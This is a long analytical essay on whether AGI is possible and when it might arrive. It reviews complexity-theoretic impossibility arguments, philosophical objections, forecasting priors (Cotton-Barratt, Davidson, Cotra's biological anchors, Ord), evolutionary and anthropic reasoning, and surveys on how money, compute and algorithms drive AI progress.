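*Intractable* here means that the time required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If the time doubled with each binary digit in the description of a situation, 100 extra digits would multiply it by about 10^30. D would be finite but larger than any possible budget. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the near future is at best a decoy, which looks like human cognition without reproducing it. They also conclude that scientists should instead use AI to develop theories of the mind.

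### Why the proof does not rule out AGI

The flaw is in the phrase "any distribution". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that 𝒟 changes meaning during the argument. At first it describes what people do in real situations. In the formal proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly, including ones unrelated to people. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is among the things no method can learn.

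Real behaviour has a lot of structure. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess, which excludes most of the distributions that the proof allows. Learning methods can exploit such structure through their *inductive biases*, the kinds of pattern they are built to find easily. Networks designed for images learn from photographs much more easily than a method with no built-in assumptions would. A summary of one of van Rooij's talks in Neerlandistiek (2024) includes the same condition, describing learning as hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models".

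Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the argument with image recognition. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also prove that no program can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although programs have done this well since 2012. It would even prove that no program can learn the trivial task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

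Guerzhoy also considers how somebody might repair the proof. People can carry out algorithms, and some algorithms, such as encryption with a secret random key, produce outputs that nobody can predict from examples. But failing to guess a secret key isn't interesting evidence about intelligence. People also have small working memories, so they write down the intermediate steps of long calculations, and a program that sees those steps may learn the task much more easily. A repaired proof would have to identify behaviour that is impossible to learn and also matters for intelligence. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody else has proved it either.

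No benchmark could refute the theorem, because the theorem describes how the required time grows with problem size, and every benchmark has a fixed size. Language models are still relevant to how people interpret it, because they predict what people write far better than chance. For written text, that is more than Ingenia had to achieve. This supports the objection that real human data are much easier to learn from than the worst case.

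Even a repaired proof would leave other routes to AGI open, because it covers only programs that learn to act as people do from examples of human behavior. AGI as defined here only has to do the work, and it could use methods people wouldn't, just as the best chess programs play moves that no person would find. A system could learn by trial and error, keeping whatever solves the problem, without imitating anyone.

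Scaling might also run into a limit unrelated to this theorem. *Over the Edge of Chaos?* (2026) suggests that excess complexity in AI systems could create sharp boundaries in their performance. Such a limit might stop only one family of designs, in which case AGI would still be possible but would need a new idea.

### Arguments that no computer could do it

Some philosophers and scientists argue that AGI is impossible but do not base their argument on a theorem about learning. Belsunces Gonçalves cites Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith (2019) and Ragnar Fjelland (2020) among those who dispute that AGI is technically feasible.

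Landgrebe and Smith argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that nobody can write an adequate model of a system as complex as the human mind. Conversation is one of their main examples. What a person says next depends on their history, their aims and a context that keeps changing, so they think no set of equations or training examples could capture it.

One reply is that the brain is a physical system with general intelligence, so at least one arrangement of matter can produce it. Landgrebe and Smith can accept this and still say that brains are too complex to model. They would then have to show that a machine needs an accurate model of a mind to do what minds do, which is doubtful. Meteorologists can't predict the weather on a particular day two months from now, but their models produce realistic storms. Similarly, a machine could hold a useful conversation without predicting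 what any particular person would have said.

The chatbots of 2025 and 2026 can discuss almost any subject at length, which is strong evidence against the claim about conversation. It is weaker evidence against the broader argument, because Landgrebe and Smith could still be right that some important kind of work depends on aspects of human life that no model captures, though they would need to say which kind.

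Fjelland, building on Hubert Dreyfus's work, argues that much of what people know is tacit, meaning that they can't fully put it into words. People acquire this knowledge, he says, by having bodies, growing up in a culture and acting in the world, and computers do none of these things. The success of language models suggests that written text contains more of this knowledge than many people expected, but it doesn't show that text contains all of it. A nurse who senses that a patient is getting worse, for example, may be relying on signs that nobody has written down.

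The chapter on robots in the AAAI report partly agrees with Fjelland. It argues that text leaves out the everyday knowledge people take for granted, and that watching video passively can't teach a system how to act. But it treats this as a reason to build robots that learn through interaction. It says the field may already have some or even most of the building blocks, and that there are "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied agents that perform at a human level or beyond. On that view, Fjelland has found a difficult engineering problem. To show that AGI is impossible, he would also have to explain why a machine with a body and years of experience could not acquire the same knowledge.

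One objection to the reply about brains is Penrose's claim that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate. If he is right, AGI is impossible on digital computers, but perhaps not on a machine that uses the same processes. Recent benchmark results can't disprove the claim, since a computer might do well on every test so far and still fail at something else. But they make the claim less relevant to timelines, because they shorten the list of intellectual tasks that might need such processes.

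The existence of brains shows that general intelligence is possible, but it is much weaker evidence about when people will build it, because it does not show how many ideas they still need. Similarly, the Sun shows that nuclear fusion is possible, but no fusion plant yet supplies a grid with electricity, although physicists have worked on fusion power since the 1950s.

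## The case that nobody knows the difficulty, and how to forecast anyway

The evidence so far is compatible with AGI being nearly finished, needing a thousand times more effort, or needing ideas nobody will have this century. A forecaster who can't choose between these can still give each a probability. The forum essay *AGI as a Black Swan Event* explains why this is harder than ordinary statistics. Anyone can guess that a stranger is between one and two metres tall, because people have measured many heights. But a technological breakthrough often happens only once, and with AGI it isn't clear which trends are relevant.

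### A prior for a problem of unknown scale

The log-uniform prior, which gives every tenfold range of difficulty the same probability, comes from Cotton-Barratt's 2014 essay. He had in mind problems so unfamiliar that no tenfold range holds more than about 30% of the probability. Research problems are often this unfamiliar, and dividing them into parts may not make them easier to estimate, since a single part can contain nearly all the difficulty. By contrast, we can estimate how long it takes to proofread a 100,000-word book, because the pages are similar and we know roughly how long one takes.

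His argument for the prior starts from a graph of someone's beliefs, with difficulty on a logarithmic scale. A person who doesn't know the order of magnitude will have a smooth, wide curve, probably with one peak. Any short stretch of a curve like that is nearly flat, and a flat line on this scale is a log-uniform distribution. The line can't be flat forever, because the probabilities have to add up to 1, so the forecaster picks a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

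P = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the field has already spent z without success, every difficulty below z is ruled out. The chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem becomes

1 / [z × (ln y − ln z)]

Suppose a problem might take anywhere from $1 million to $1 trillion to solve, and the field has spent $1 billion on it without success. Before anyone started, the chance of solving it by this point was ln(1,000)/ln(1,000,000), or 50%. Now the next million dollars has about a 1 in 6,900 chance of solving it, and doubling the total to $2 billion has a 10% chance. If total spending reaches $100 billion without a solution, another million has only a 1 in 230,000 chance, but another doubling has a 30% chance.

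The odds of success with each doubling rise only because the forecaster was sure that a trillion dollars would be enough. When a field has failed for that long, people should also doubt that upper limit.

Cotton-Barratt describes cases where the flat line is a bad approximation. If people already know a slow but reliable method, much of the probability is concentrated around the amount of effort that method requires. The formula also overstates the chance that the very next unit of effort will succeed. For example, it's clear that another $100 won't produce fusion power today, even though nobody knows how hard fusion power is.

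Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a related model a year earlier. A forecaster who knows nothing about the scale of a problem has no basis for choosing x or y, and their beliefs should take the same form whether effort is measured in dollars or billions of dollars. After z units of failed effort, this leads to a *Pareto distribution*, in which the chance that the difficulty exceeds d is (z/d)^α. One more unit of effort then succeeds with a chance of α/z. A smaller α means that such problems tend to be harder and the wait longer. Lindy's Law, which we used earlier for the arrival of new paradigms, is the case where α is 1 and time replaces effort.

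In the dollar example, an α of 0.145 gives the same 1 in 6,900 chance of success from the next million dollars as the log-uniform model. But after $100 billion, the Pareto model still gives just under 10% for another doubling, compared with 30% in the log-uniform model, because the Pareto model has no upper limit on difficulty. Cotton-Barratt thought most people would find it easier to guess a range of difficulties than a value for α.

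In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used the model to forecast when researchers will have a clear idea of how much work remains, not when AGI itself will arrive. They compare this point to an aircraft starting to taxi towards the runway. According to *New Paper*, a notice from MIRI, the research institute that released their work, they concluded that a Pareto distribution should make people emphasize short-term plans more than a less skewed distribution with the same median would.

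Two forecasters could both name 2096 as their median date for general intelligence and still differ about a hundredfold on the chance of reaching it in the next ten years. AI research is 70 years old, so Lindy's Law gives a median wait of another 70 years and a 12.5% chance of success in the next ten. A bell curve with the same median and a standard deviation of 20 years gives about 0.1% for those ten years.

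Both models assume that the problem has a solution. A reader challenged this assumption in the comments on the Global Priorities Project essay, asking how long he should expect to practise a levitation spell from Harry Potter before it worked. Cotton-Barratt agreed that the models had this gap and suggested multiplying the result by the probability that the task is possible.

Failure should also lower p, though usually not by much. If p was 90% at the start of the dollar example, it falls to 82% after the first billion, and the chance of success from the next doubling falls from 10% to 8%. Cotton-Barratt thought that in practice people could skip this calculation and use their best current estimate of p.

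### Davidson's semi-informative priors

A forecaster can also ask how often ambitious research succeeds. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began. Once a year, this person hears how many researchers and how much computing power the field has, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to AGI being developed by 2036. He defines AGI as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

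He starts with Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance of an event that has never happened. After n failed trials, it gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success. With 64 years without AGI by 2020, the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

But before any trials, the same rule gives a chance of 1 in 2. Someone using it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since counting in months instead of years raises the ten-year figure to 99%. Davidson still counts failures but replaces the rule's fixed assumptions with four inputs.

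The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the very first trial succeeds, so it describes how hard the problem looked at the outset. The number of *virtual successes* controls how quickly failures change that estimate. The *start date* says when failures begin to count, and the *trial definition* says what counts as one attempt. If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is

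1 / (N + n/v)

For his central estimate, Davidson sets N to 300 and v to 1 and counts calendar years from 1956. The chance of AGI is 1 in 300 in the first year and falls to 1 in 364 after 64 years without it. The total chance over the 16 years to 2036 is 4.2%.

The first-trial probability matters most and is also the hardest to choose. Davidson looked at four kinds of comparison:

- Serious scientific fields often achieve their central aims. The 11 examples he lists took a median of 75 years, but a list of successes leaves out the failures. After allowing for this, he gets a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50.
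- Scientists are trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies at the moment. If each had a high chance per year, we would expect several to arrive every decade, which suggests a figure below 1/100.
- Technologies that transform work and society have appeared perhaps twice in history, which suggests a figure below 1/130.
- Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in a given year. The data here are the best of the four, but proving a theorem may not be much like building AGI.

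He calls all of these arguments weak and prefers a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5% to 9% probability of AGI by 2036.

The other inputs change the result less than one might expect. If N is 100, fifty years of failure reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 150 with one virtual success and to 1 in 600 with a tenth of one. Davidson considers the larger drop an overreaction. Starting the count in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises the central figure only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work, lowers it to 3.1% when Davidson weights each year by its technological progress. Without that weighting the figure would be 0.2%, because the count would include thousands of years in which technology advanced very slowly.

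The definition of a trial makes a bigger difference. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as one trial, and did the same for the computing power used to train the largest model. These definitions, like the log-uniform prior, treat each proportional increase in effort as equally promising, so faster growth means more trials per year. He estimated that AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole. The faster rate gives about two and a half times as many trials each year.

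| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave the three definitions equal initial weight, reserved 10% for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

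The inputs assumed in the compute row already look too low. In his more conservative case, the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million, and chips would provide a hundred times as much computation per dollar as in 2020. That run would use about 2,200 times as much computation as GPT-3, the largest model at the time. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI has measured, training runs passed that level less than five years after GPT-3.

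Including the hypothesis that AGI is impossible answers the objection to the simpler models and shows that the decades of failure prove little. If someone in 1956 gave a 20% chance that AGI was impossible and set the first-trial probability at 1/300, that 20% would have risen to only 23% by 2020. Davidson concludes that the failure so far can't justify a very low forecast. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance by 2036 must have expected from the beginning that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

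Davidson acknowledges that the model treats every trial as equally likely to succeed, although AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1997. He also tested versions in which AGI needs several achievements in sequence, as Benson-Tilsen believes it does. When he kept the chance of success in the first century the same, these versions gave much lower odds than the simple model at first but came within a factor of two of it after about 50 years. This agreement depends on not knowing how many steps are left, so someone with good reason to think that several remain should assign a lower probability.

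Davidson also calculated the probability of AGI by 2036 assuming it had not arrived by 2025, and the central estimate fell from 8.0% to 4.6%. That is much lower than most current forecasts because the model leaves out evidence from AI systems themselves. Someone who starts at 4.6% and now puts the probability at 50% must believe that recent results were about 20 times more likely if AGI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. Sceptics and enthusiasts disagree largely about whether benchmark scores and time horizons are such strong evidence.

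### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the difficulty directly. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* contrasts her method with Davidson's. He assumes we know almost nothing about how AI develops, while she relies on a comparison with the human brain. Her 2020 report forecast *transformative AI*, which she described on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. At that rate, the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25. Growth could reach that rate later than AGI arrives, because the economy would need time to put such systems to use.

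Her method first estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors. It then forecasts how quickly companies will increase their spending, computation will get cheaper, and better algorithms will reduce the computation needed. Transformative AI becomes likely once a company can afford the required training run.

The anchors are far apart. Davidson, who used some of the same comparisons, assumes that a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so growing up takes about 10^24 operations. He gives Cotra's figure for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history as 10^41, which is 17 orders of magnitude higher. Between these extremes, Cotra considered training a network comparable to the brain on tasks that take seconds, weeks or years. She took a weighted average of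 the anchors.

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reports in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered the bar for what counted as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. In 2023, Davidson published a version of her model that let AI speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

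In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander looks at why the model's original date now seems too late. He draws on a 2025 review by John Crox, who replaced the model's assumptions with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected effective compute (chips and algorithms combined) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over six years, the expected rate gives a 2,200-fold increase and the measured rate a 1.5-million-fold increase.

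Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved threefold a year instead of by the 30% Cotra had assumed. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a gain of 68% a year. She assumed a lower rate because she thought a broad ability would be harder to improve than a score on a single benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like the image task, where people have already made the simple gains. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

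When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 version, the date moved to 2030. Alexander sees this as a partial vindication, since correcting one or two numbers in a model from 2020 produces a forecast that matches informed opinion today. But agreement with current opinion is a weak test, because that opinion could be wrong too. The past six years have tested the forecasts of inputs but not the anchors, the part of the model that estimates D.

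A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, makes a similar complaint. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, praised Cotra's model but replaced its anchors with his own estimates of how much compute AGI needs. Estimating that number is the hard part, according to the reply, so it is unclear how much the rest of the model contributes. Alexander argues that the exact anchors matter less than they seem to, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. He says that keeping only the most plausible anchor, which is based on a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changes the result.

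We can combine the anchors with Cotton-Barratt's prior by assuming that AGI's difficulty, measured in operations with 2020 algorithms, is log-uniform between 10^24 (a human childhood and youth) and 10^41 (evolution). Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth would bring the largest training runs to about 5 × 10^29, a third of the way across the range on a log scale. If AGI has not arrived by then, it would have a 9% chance of arriving in the next year at that pace, or 5% at Cotra's original 3.6-fold pace.

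The calculation depends on evolution providing a real upper limit on the amount of search needed. Evolution produced human intelligence, so it seems that repeating the same amount of search should be enough. Alexander notes that one critic, Nostalgebraist, thought the whole model amounted to assuming that computers would keep improving until they could repeat that search. A more basic problem is that evolution on Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky, in which case the same amount of search might not produce intelligence again.

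### What evolution can tell us

Philosophers and engineers have often argued that if a blind process like evolution could produce intelligence, people deliberately trying to build it should succeed fairly soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) separates two versions of this argument. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers will find their own solution. In the second, engineers could run evolution again on fast enough computers.

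They estimated how much computing power it would take to rerun evolution. They put the number of neurons alive at any time at about 10^25, roughly a tenth of them in insects, and assumed that a billion years of evolution would be simulated in one year. This would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The world's AI chips could perform about 2 × 10^22 operations per second in May 2026, so even the lowest estimate is about 500 million times their capacity.

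Engineers could avoid a lot of evolution's waste. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites, and mutations that have always been fatal keep recurring. But Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding this waste would cut the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or 25, so they doubted that this version of the argument works.

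Both versions assume that intelligence was not exceptionally hard to evolve. Our own existence may be no evidence for this, because there are observers only where intelligence did evolve. Even if it evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, the inhabitants of such a planet would find that evolution had succeeded, just as they would if it succeeded almost everywhere. This is called an *observation selection effect*.

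Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance of being there if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times more likely. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence is evidence for a world with more people in it. This makes tails 100 times more likely before you see your room number, and seeing that you are in one of the first ten rooms brings the odds back to even.

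The self-indication assumption strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where intelligence often evolves contains far more observers like us. It multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by about 10^1000, which would overwhelm any biological evidence against it. Many people take this as a reason to distrust the assumption. It also implies that if there is any chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like us, we should be certain that it does.

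Self-sampling gives no such boost, so its supporters have to look at the details of evolutionary history. Our existence guarantees that each step towards human intelligence happened once on Earth, but not that any step happened twice. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses and crows have since evolved memory and tool use independently. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal is therefore probably not very hard.

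This evidence has gaps. The worm-like ancestor may already have had some rare feature that all its clever descendants needed. An octopus brain may work in a way that could never develop into a human one. No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, though our ancestors may have prevented that by taking over the ecological niche.

Timing provides a second clue. Suppose evolution had to get through several *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than the period in which Earth can support life. The chance of completing n such steps within time t is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared when about 80% of Earth's habitable period had passed. If there were seven hard steps, 0.8^7, or 21%, of the planets that completed them all would have done so this early. If there were 100, the figure would be about one in five billion.

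So there were probably only a few hard steps, and most likely no more than one of them came in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But even a few hard steps can make intelligence very rare. The physicist Brandon Carter, who developed the argument, thought our late arrival suggested that it is, because if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.

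Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolution gives moderate support to the view that AGI is feasible, and more if the self-indication assumption is right. For a forecaster, this mainly makes the most extreme difficulties less likely. Evolution may have needed luck to produce the first cells, but engineers don't have to repeat that step. If evolution also needed luck to produce neurons or something in the human brain, a rerun would usually fail, so 10^41 operations would not be a safe upper limit. None of this shows how quickly engineers can find a solution that evolution found easily.

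### Ord's broad timelines

These methods produce very different numbers, and none is accurate enough to replace the others. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that we should respond by spreading our probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. He forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. He gives it about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

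His first reason is that well-informed people still disagree. In early 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027, while Ege Erdil's median estimate for the automation of remote work was 2045. Anyone with a narrow forecast would have to be confident that nearly everyone else had misread the evidence.

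His second reason is that the experts' forecasts are broader than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AGI very soon. He considers 2028 the single most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this distribution would conclude that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive.

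That goes a little too far, as Ord partly admits. Two broad forecasts can still disagree about the years that matter most. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 63% chance of arrival by the end of the next US presidential term, while Davidson gives 8% by 2036, and a government should plan very differently for each. Disagreement among experts is also only a rough guide to how uncertain we should be, since many rely on the same few trends and could all be wrong in the same direction.

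Ord warns against two mistakes in planning. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. The second is to wait for clear evidence, which will probably come too late for anything except hasty measures.

He recommends hedging against an early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by giving short timelines somewhat more attention than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may hedge too much, and may be neglecting projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

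Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence. On his forecast, there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A project that had its effect in 2038 would keep half. That is a real loss, but a slower project can still be the right choice, because someone's best project is often several times better than their second best. He adds that work done now may be worth more because few people are doing it, which favours quicker projects.

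Long timelines also change which plans make sense. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, the leading companies and the balance between the United States and China may be different, and public feeling about AI may be much stronger. Ord therefore advises people not to tailor everything to today's politics. He also advises them not to stake their credibility on a single year. Many people took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction, and he expects some of them to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes without incident.

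He would spread the work across the community, with some people preparing for AI that arrives within a few years and others starting projects that need a decade. An individual can then specialise in one scenario without believing it is the most likely.

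## How much AI progress responds to money, computing power and researchers

Todd expects AI progress to slow sharply once budgets stop growing, while Benson-Tilsen thinks even a much larger budget would barely speed up the search for missing ideas. Nobody can test either claim on AGI yet, but there is evidence about how much extra money, chips and researchers have advanced AI so far.

### The 2009 survey about $100 billion a year

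In March 2009, 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on general intelligence in Washington DC, estimated when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to seem human, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human ability. The survey also asked how these dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that most respondents didn't expect the money to make a big difference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the extra funding changed their estimates by only a few years.

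*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that many survey respondents thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated researchers, who did not depend on massive funding. One argued that AGI would require new tools built from earlier tools, which would take time to mature even in a crash project. Several thought massive funding would slow the field because scholars would turn to administration and getting rich. The respondents were especially sceptical of funding concentrated in a few approaches, and several preferred modest grants to many different groups.

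The survey is weak evidence about what AI researchers in general believed. Six of the 21 respondents were PhD students, and people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. Because of a typo, some respondents also read $1 billion instead of $100 billion, so the results may understate how much difference respondents expected $100 billion to make.

Goertzel and colleagues thought the answers were probably sincere, since the people giving them would benefit most from extra funding. But AGI was a small specialty in 2009, and its members could reasonably have feared that the $100 billion would go to somebody else. One of them warned that massive funding makes a field oppress dissenting views.

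Spending has since passed the figure in the question, even if only a seventh of the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend in 2026 counts as work towards AGI. Companies have put much of this money into language models, which is close to what the respondents advised against, and the models have improved enormously. The general claim that money won't help AI progress much now looks wrong.

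It may still have been right in 2009. When the survey asked which technical approach would produce human-level AI, no approach, including neural networks, had strong support from more than a few respondents. A funder who followed their advice would probably have spent little on deep learning. In Levin and Maas's terms, the field was not yet on the runway.

Computing was also far more expensive in 2009. If chip performance per dollar had improved since then at its recent rate of 49% a year, $100 billion in 2009 would have bought about as much computation as $114 million does now. The real figure may be several times higher, because earlier chips probably improved more slowly, but a single leading training run can now cost more than $114 million. No budget in 2009 could have bought the computation that companies use today, whatever ideas researchers had.

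The respondents could still be right about AGI. If it needs several more theoretical breakthroughs, the spending since 2009 has greatly improved language models without bringing AGI much closer.

### What researchers say about each input

Later surveys asked about past AI progress, which respondents had seen. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, researchers estimated how much less progress there would have been with less of each input. The survey had 738 respondents, but each question went to only some of them.

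| Imagined change | Median estimate of progress lost |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort over a decade | 25% |
| Half as much funding over a decade | 35% |
| Half as much work on training datasets over a decade | 50% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms over a decade | 50% |
| Computing becomes 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times | 60% |

If halving the number of researchers leaves 75% of the progress, and the same relationship holds for increases, then doubling the number speeds up progress by only a third. A ten-year project would take seven and a half years. This suggests slightly better returns than the earlier illustration of the stepping-on-toes effect, in which doubling the staff sped up progress by 23%.

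Cheaper computing has the largest effect in the table, partly because the question involved a larger change. In the hypothetical, computing is four times as expensive as it really was, while the number of researchers is only halved. If the same relationship held, cutting researchers to a quarter would reduce progress by 44%, still less than the 60% for computing.

The answers are not entirely consistent. Respondents thought halving all funding would do less damage than halving work on datasets alone, even though a funding cut would presumably reduce dataset work too. They may have assumed that laboratories would protect their most valuable work from the cuts, or they may not have compared the questions.

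The 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, repeated the question about inputs. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that cheaper computing again ranked first and that respondents thought every input had contributed substantially. Opinions varied widely, and unexpectedly many people answered 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some had misunderstood the question.

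Researchers gave a different impression when asked about their own projects. In 2022 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed more than 500 AI researchers in the United States. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), in *Resource Democratization*, report that 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant project, while 52% said the same of large amounts of computing power. If their budget doubled, about half said they would hire people first, and about a fifth said they would buy computing power first.

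Still, 59% of these researchers strongly agreed that more computing power had led to progress over the past decade, and 31% strongly agreed that better algorithms had. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for computing power and 53% for algorithms.

Researchers can think that computing power drives the field and still want to hire a colleague before buying chips. Most respondents to CSET's survey worked at universities, where a small project can use a method that someone else discovered on a large cluster. The respondents who used the most computing power worried most about not having enough, and CSET notes that heavy users more often made it their top spending priority. The companies closest to AGI use even more, so their needs are probably closer to this minority's than to the average respondent's.

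The survey also took place before ChatGPT was released, and the prediction that computing power would matter less has not held up well so far. Todd and Epoch AI both say that computing power has kept growing rapidly and has contributed a lot to AI progress. But the respondents were forecasting a decade, and if growth in chips slows around 2030, algorithms could still account for more of the progress.

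### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

Forecasters usually count better algorithms as a separate source of progress, because they let a developer get the same performance with less computation. One study estimated that the algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations produced this gain.

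Gundlach and colleagues first trained small models, changing one component at a time and measuring how much computation each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements cut that computation by less than half. Multiplying the separate savings suggested that a modern transformer should be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. The measured gain was only 7.9 times, since some of the savings overlapped. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could explain only about a 76-fold gain. The published estimate was 290 times larger.

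In a comparison at different scales, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to larger training runs gave an advantage of about 77 times at the scale of 2017, the year the transformer appeared. At the scale of 2023, switching to an early form of the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations by 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

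So the transformer became more valuable as companies trained larger models, even without further inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that someone who had kept using only 10^16 operations per training run might have gained as little as 20-fold from better algorithms over eleven years, or 31% a year. For developers whose training runs kept growing, the 3,360-fold gain comes to 110% a year.

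This matters a great deal when spending slows. If Todd's threefold yearly gain from algorithms were independent of computing power and companies stopped enlarging their training runs, effective compute would still triple every year and take 2.1 years to grow tenfold. At the 31% rate, it would take 8.5 years. The 31% rate comes from much smaller models than today's and may not apply to them, but progress could slow far more than it would if algorithmic gains were independent of computing power.

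The measured speed of algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a larger transformer every year, always using the same efficient variant of the design. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but not at all if it is an ordinary transformer, which always needs twice as much computing power as the variant. The 63% comes from training larger models, so a forecaster who extrapolates it would count the growth in computing power twice.

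Money may also help researchers discover algorithms. An innovation that helps mainly at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment, or even make a small model worse, so researchers who can't afford a large test might abandon it. Byrnes instead expects someone to discover an algorithm that works extremely well on very little hardware. There is no example of this in the history of language models, though he would reply that they are the wrong kind of AI to look at.

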